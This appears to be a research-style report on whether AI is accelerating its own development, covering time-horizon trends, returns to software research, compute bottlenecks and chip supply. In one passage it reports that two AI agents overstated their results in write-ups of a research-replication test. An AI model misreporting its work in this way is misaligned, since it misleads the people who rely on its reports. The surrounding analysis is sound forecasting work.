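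The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which implies a doubling every 5.7 months. Models crossed most of the easy stretch in that period. From an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, each doubling took about 4.2 months, even though doublings had become harder. Unless the new tasks are unusually easy for their length, the easy stretch makes the recent speed-up look smaller than it was.

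### One step or continuing acceleration

A shorter doubling time could reflect a one-time increase in the growth rate, after which doubling times stay roughly constant, or an ongoing acceleration in which they keep falling.

The two main measures currently show different trends. METR's estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slightly longer than the 89 days it calculated in January for the period since 2024, which suggests that the doubling time has stopped falling. Growth in the ECI sped up around April 2024 and, at least at Anthropic, perhaps again in late 2025. Both comparisons are imperfect, because METR changed its tasks and Anthropic is only one company. There is strong evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but the evidence for further acceleration since then is at most suggestive.

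Fitting curves to the existing data does not show whether growth has been faster than exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four possible paths for AI ability, using METR's results up to GPT-5.2. Steady exponential growth of the horizon, two curves with more flexible shapes that bent upwards, and a curve that levels off all fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Steady growth reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, while one of the accelerating curves reaches it at the end of 2029. The analysis also tried a curve with a singularity, but the data barely constrained the singularity's date.

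A simple projection shows how long it might take to tell exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth. Both columns start at 27 hours in November 2026, and their first doubling takes 3.6 months. In the second column, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from November 2026 | Steady doubling | Doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours |
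| 12 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 36 | 28,000 hours | infinite |

After a year, the accelerating path is ahead by a factor of only 1.4, less than the usual uncertainty about a single model's horizon. After two years the difference is unmistakable, but by then even the steady path has reached tasks that take a person 16 months of full-time work, and METR cannot time several engineers on hundreds of such tasks. It is also unclear what so long a horizon means, according to the note on the method's limits, because people rarely work for months without feedback or help from others.

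The trends since 2023 and since 2024 share most of their data, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether growth is still speeding up. Doubling times from separate periods would be more informative, if the tasks and their human completion times stayed the same. Tests of judgement would also help, because an acceleration limited to checkable tasks might come more from how companies train their models than from a general gain in ability.

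Whether the speed-up lasts depends partly on its cause. Developers can switch to reasoning models only once, and they can raise the share of computing power used to train them only until it takes up most of the budget. Acceleration from these changes should therefore fade, but help from AI in research could keep growing as the models improve. METR tentatively estimates, according to Lorica, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

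Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to contribute more and more even to sustain a constant faster pace. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the amount of AI help that first doubled the pace would soon be too little to maintain it. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its old rate for several years without faster growth in compute or staff, its benchmark scores would show a single increase in pace, even though AI's contribution to the research would have risen throughout.

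## Is AI's help with its own software strong enough to sustain acceleration?

AI can speed up AI research without starting an acceleration that feeds itself. Anthropic's recent speed-up came while the company was also adding staff and chips, and might fade if those stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep raising the pace, with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

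returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The three terms correspond, in order, to the steps of the loop. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to a company's research effort, and more effort yields better algorithms.

The simpler condition, that the returns to research (r) exceed one, applies only when 1% better software adds 1% to research effort, as it would if AI did all the research. While people still do much of the work, 1% better software adds less, so r has to be higher to sustain acceleration.

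### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first and third terms and calculate how large the second would have to be. For the returns to research, r, they assume that each year algorithms became about three times as efficient, while research staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. Output and input grew at the same rate, so r is about 1.

For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, 1% more training compute went with a gain of about 0.065 points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as 1% more compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

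The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up from AI at about fourfold in a survey the company published in April 2026. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

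On the same scale, 16 points correspond to a 12-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, the loop would have sustained itself only if those points had also multiplied research effort by 12. The table shows what smaller speed-ups imply. The first two rows show the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. The percentages assume continuous compounding.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Gain in research effort per point | Product of the three terms |
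|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| about 12-fold | 15% | 1 |

A product of 0.56 would still multiply the effect of new staff or chips by about 2.3. But progress would stop accelerating once growth in those outside inputs stopped accelerating.

### Why the 9% is uncertain

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It rests on people's own impressions, and being four times as fast at engineering does not produce four times the research, because labour is only one of the inputs. The figures also concern different models, since staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points lead up to Claude Opus 4.8. Single points on the index mean little, because the scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126, with a range from 121 to 130.

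The average could also understate the current value. The condition depends on how much the next point would add, but the average includes early points that may have added almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each would have added 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

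Company budgets offer another way to estimate the second term. If a company spends efficiently, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by AI labour's share of the research budget. Older estimates of the trade-off between training compute and the compute for running a model imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. For a point to add 15% to research effort, AI labour would therefore have to be at least half of the budget, and all of it at the low end of that range.

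No company publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it is still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments. At 10% of the budget, a point would add only 1.5% to 3%, well below the 9% from the survey. By both methods, the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, but the estimates of how weak differ. The budget method also shows why the loop should get stronger as companies move spending from people to AI.

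### How fast algorithms improve

The 15% threshold depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ by a factor of more than six. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who found a threefold yearly gain in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put that gain at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Estimates for the whole training process are higher, at 3.5-fold in Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year.

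The next table shows how the threshold changes if research effort triples each year and capability responds to efficiency as before.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6.3-fold | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

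If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the 9% from the staff survey is enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining already. If they improve 6.3-fold, that 9% is almost exactly at the threshold. But these two rows may set the threshold too low, because the higher estimates cover more recent years, when companies had begun to put much more AI labour into research. If total effort more than tripled each year, r is lower than in the table.

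Benchmark scores are not enough to determine which estimate is right. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Each 2.7-fold gain in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined corresponds to 6.5 points, so the two together grew about tenfold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with its long-run trend, algorithms improved only about 2.2-fold, but if compute hardly grew, algorithms account for nearly all of the tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

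Gundlach and colleagues' result also suggests that some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Researchers measured all of these rates while compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate what software could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more compute, and might have found others if they had expected less.

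### Estimates of the returns to software research

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tracked its progress from 2013 to 2024. They converted each update's gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives an estimate for r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with a true value of 1.

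Even these data leave out some of the research. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks. Much of the work behind that jump took place outside computer chess, so a count of Stockfish tests doesn't include it.

For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field. The median r was above one in each case, but not by a statistically significant margin. They also report that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Effort surely does matter, so this mainly shows how little we can learn about r from the data.

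*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend below one, in one case to 0.38.

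Ho and Whitfill then measured research input for language models differently, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, and compute made up about two thirds of the research cost. The combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, so r was just under 1. Using the paper count instead gives an r roughly twice as high for language models.

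Neither measure captures all the relevant research. Companies build on academic work, which has probably grown more slowly than their own budgets. Including that work would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. A fixed supply of compute for experiments would have the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill calculate that it could cut the effective returns to about a third of their size, which would put all of their estimates below one.

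According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's 2025 report and the study by Erdil and colleagues do agree that past software discoveries do not make new ones so much easier that a fixed amount of research would produce accelerating progress. Acceleration therefore requires a growing supply of research effort, which AI might provide. It is unclear whether that would be enough, since the plausible values of r extend well to either side of one, as in Davidson and Houlden's estimate.

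### What full automation might do

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, draw a bolder conclusion from much of the same evidence. They accept that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years and consider what would happen if it took over all AI research.

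Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

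They then average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The exponent p in the growth equation is therefore 1.39, and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

Much of this speed comes from the high value of λ. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would find 2.6 times as many ideas, and Ho and Whitfill call values above one unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

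The measured r also may not be the relevant one. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates describe how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently companies run those models. More efficient training makes AI researchers better without increasing their number.

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, when AI does part of the research, while Chan and colleagues ask how strong it would be if AI did all of it. The budget method connects the two questions. If AI labour took up the entire research budget and r were 1, the product of the three terms would be between about 1 and 2. Full automation could therefore be just enough to sustain acceleration, or comfortably more than enough, provided that experiments did not limit progress.

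Forecasts of how soon this might happen vary. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

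### What AI already does in AI research

AI companies report that their models are quickly taking over research work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The number of lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

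Chan and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that covers whole pieces of work. Anthropic estimates, from its own measurements, that AI completed 26% of research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The code figures are a weaker measure of research progress, because more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. Even if research effort had risen eightfold over the 16 ECI points, the gain would be 13% per point, just below the 15% threshold.

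Results on tests of research skill are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in AI companies' own evaluations, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. GPT-6, for example, still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

Finding a new method appears to be harder still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to match a training method that people had recently invented. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain respectively, and both overstated their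 results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

The comparison sets a high bar, because the human method was a published success and most human projects never produce one. It also covers only one problem. Still, the result contrasts sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol's more routine work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that it carried out the later stages of another model's training with fairly loose instructions. Applying known methods evidently takes much less invention than finding a better one.

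AI systems can also produce complete research papers, but the standard so far is modest. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

The evidence suggests that AI has greatly increased the supply of engineering but contributes much less to inventing new methods. Anthropic's account is similar. The Decoder reports the company as saying that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a small percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could still limit the pace if they include the ones that lead to new approaches.

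### A spurt that runs out

AI helps most where a program can quickly check whether a change worked. A developer can find out within minutes whether new code makes a model run faster, but may need a large training run to judge a new model design. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the easily checked improvements run out.

A spurt can end early. Suppose that AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half of a system's computing cost, and that the product of the three terms starts at 1.2. As that process improves, its share of the cost shrinks, which lowers the product. The product reaches 1 when the process is 40% more efficient and the whole system is only 17% more efficient. After a tenfold improvement in the process, the product is about 0.2. Some processes also have a natural limit. For instance, a program that already uses half of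 a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed.

METR observed something like this in July 2026. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly collect the fruit they can reach and find little more by searching longer.

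The agents' results come from a single run. A plateau for one generation of AI does not show that the whole loop will stall, because a more capable model could find improvements that its predecessor could not. The loop's strength depends on how much higher each new generation's plateau is, which a test of one generation cannot measure.

Training data could prolong a spurt in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues note that models now learn mathematics and coding largely from their own attempts, because software can check the answers. Much of AI research allows the same kind of practice. Capability may improve much less in biology and other fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An AI good only at optimisation might still discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would spread the gains more widely.

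Companies could measure the missing second term directly. Cunningham and colleagues recommend randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then compare their results. Separate trials for optimisation and open-ended research would also show whether AI's help was spreading beyond work that is easy to check.

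## Can better software make up for scarce computing power?

In the simplest version of the software loop, the number of chips affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. That version assumes chips are used only to run AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and some new training methods bring large gains only in large training runs. Either constraint could stall the loop if the number of chips is fixed, even when the returns to research (r) are well above one.

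### Three uses for the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between training compute, used to produce the finished model, experimental compute, used to test ideas for better models, and inference compute, used to run finished models, including those that work as AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, these uses compete, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left to test their ideas.

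AI companies seem to spend far more on research than on producing finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that (10%) paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work, including trial runs for the released models. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

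These budgets show that companies value experiments highly today, but not what would happen if AI labour became abundant while compute for experiments stayed scarce. Researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas early or trying ideas on a small model first, but eventually they have to find out whether an idea works at full size.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

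Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort as a combination of experimental compute (E) and labour (L), which can be human or AI:

research effort = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Gamma (γ) is the weight of compute, and sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour. The table shows what happens if compute stays fixed, labour grows and the two have equal weight. The last column gives the exponent p that the software loop eventually approaches when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If research needed no experiments, those values would give a p of 1.2.

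| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Eventual p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | 250,000-fold | 1.2 |

The same loop accelerates in the last row and fades in the other two. When σ is above one, r only has to exceed one for progress to explode, as in the simple version. When σ is exactly one, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. When σ is below one, progress can explode only if β is negative, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed group of human researchers produce an explosion without AI.

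To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying so much more compute that staff took a smaller share of their spending, compute must be a good substitute for labour. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering headcount, wages, chip rental prices and the amount of compute.

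Their first specification uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, AI labour could largely make up for scarce compute.

The second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. If research compute and the compute for a leading model both grow 100-fold, this number stays the same. Chips became cheaper, but leading models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also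 rises.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The first specification has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of leading models should not have changed the estimate, and the adjustment changed it completely.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "compute to train models" and $1 billion on research in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments almost constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI notes that the meaning of the split in the press report is unclear, and its own estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that other research compute was nine times as large as the compute for final training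 runs. An error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed as companies grew.

The two specifications disagree about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run 1,000 tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this fixed advantage postpones the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from ever smaller tests.

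### Methods that pay off only at scale

Small tests can mislead when a method's value depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible. They found that most of the progress they could explain came from methods whose value depends on the size of the training run.

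They first took a small transformer and removed or replaced one modern component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training). For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test raises the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

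Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at modest performance to 29-fold at better performance. By contrast, an early transformer and a modern one improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements help about equally at any size.

A second change that depends on scale is in how to split a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. A 2022 study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones.

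Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to about 10^22 operations, the compute that the long-run trend among notable models implies for 2023. At that scale, the switch to the transformer brings a 352-fold gain and the new budget rule another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

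The exact figures are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The two changes would still account for most of the gain even if the difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale were 25% larger or smaller than estimated. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with small models by training several sizes and comparing the trends. A test at a single small size would have greatly underestimated that advantage. AI researchers could also compare trends across small models, although long extrapolations are risky and some methods may show no benefit until a run is large.

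### If training compute stopped growing

The standard formula sets capability equal to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute (A × T), so that better algorithms can always make up for less compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, they have no effect until training compute grows.

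| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | A × T, with T = 100 | min(A, T) × T, with T = 100 | min(A, T) × T, with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability stalls at 10,000 no matter how good the algorithms become. Ten times as much training compute raises this ceiling 100-fold. Once A passes T, better algorithmic efficiency no longer raises capability, so the product of elasticities around the software loop falls to zero, even if AI does all the research and r is high.

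While training compute stays ahead of A, both formulas give the same results. Data from a period when compute grew quickly may therefore look the same whether or not progress would stall without that growth. Experiments at several fixed sizes, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, are more informative.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes a related approach and treats algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on compute. This assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the paper's forecasts are not evidence against one.

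Cunningham and colleagues point out, in reply to their own extreme model, that the bias towards large runs may exist only because researchers expected compute to keep growing. One can imagine people knowing exactly which design would lead to superintelligence but lacking the compute to use it. In reality, nobody has had much reason to look for such a design, or any means of testing it. Researchers who expected a fixed supply of chips would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then be possible without more compute, but only if research changed direction.

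Some evidence suggests that small training runs can keep improving. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and assumed it gave at most a threefold gain, so they may have underestimated progress at small scale.

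Gains from data might not last, however. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to be a one-time boost. They think AI could do more to supply data for later stages of training, for example by helping build practice environments.

How much scale matters for forecasts also depends on how researchers measure progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. These models are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale, but their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. The design doesn't change, so this apparent progress comes entirely from the increase in compute.

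In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects such effects to weaken the case for a software explosion only slightly. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow only modestly in that time, so growth in compute adds little to the measured gains, and most of them would remain if compute stopped growing. Growth in compute could account for more of the gains in estimates that compare models over a decade. Davidson asks companies to publish data that would show which case applies.

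### Progress at Anthropic

The extreme model fits poorly with what Anthropic has disclosed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, adds that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training. One commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

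Software therefore achieved a great deal without enormous training runs. But Kaplan's figures come from a company whose stock of chips was growing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute serves customers, but the amount available for research also grew substantially.

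Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms could still matter most if companies need a lot of compute to discover better ones, even when the resulting models take fairly little compute to train. A shortage of compute would then limit experiments before it limited training.

Tadepalli (2026) uses a similar argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to question METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute. Accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

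Tadepalli's main example uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This form implies that σ equals one. Quadrupling labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples. If compute is fixed, r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to sustain itself. That threshold is near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for software research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9.

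### An experiment that could settle the matter

AI companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be even cheaper.

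The teams would need to have very different amounts of labour. In the equal-weight example, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide such small gaps, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to detect them. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold respectively. A company could test this by running ten times as many AI agents for some teams while giving every team the same compute for experiments.

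The company would also have to test the resulting methods in training runs of several sizes, including the largest it can run. Otherwise, a team could appear successful because it found many improvements that work only in small models, or unsuccessful because its best idea works only in large models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. Regular figures of this kind would show whether companies shift compute from experiments to AI labour as models improve. But companies choose this allocation while buying more chips, so the figures alone cannot show how research would adapt to a fixed supply.

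A longer trial could test directly whether better software can make up for scarce chips. Some teams would get each new generation of AI researchers but a fixed compute budget for experiments and training runs, while other teams' budgets would grow. If the fixed-budget teams kept finding improvements as fast as before, better software could make up for the shortage. If their progress faded while the other teams' continued, the software feedback loop would depend on the supply of compute.

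## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has doubled every seven to nine months in recent years. ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, plans to raise its capacity by only 30% in 2027. Computing power can grow faster than the number of machines because AI takes a rising share of the chip industry's output and because newer chips do more calculations. Once AI's share can't rise any further, growth will depend much more on how quickly companies can build machines, factories and power supplies.

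An AI chip passes through several industries before anyone can use it, and a few companies dominate most of them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Some customers want to order three or four years ahead |
| Chip factories | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Years to build |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
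| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Needed at least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | Weeks to three months to install chips in a finished building |

Epoch AI estimated the three production times. Including installation, a wafer can take almost seven months to become working compute, even if every factory and building already exists.

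### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was still investigating another 30% increase for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion machines, an older type that chipmakers also need, starting from a capacity of about 130 in 2026.

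This would be slower growth than in 2026. ASML expected to ship over 45% more EUV machines that year than in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the July earnings call.

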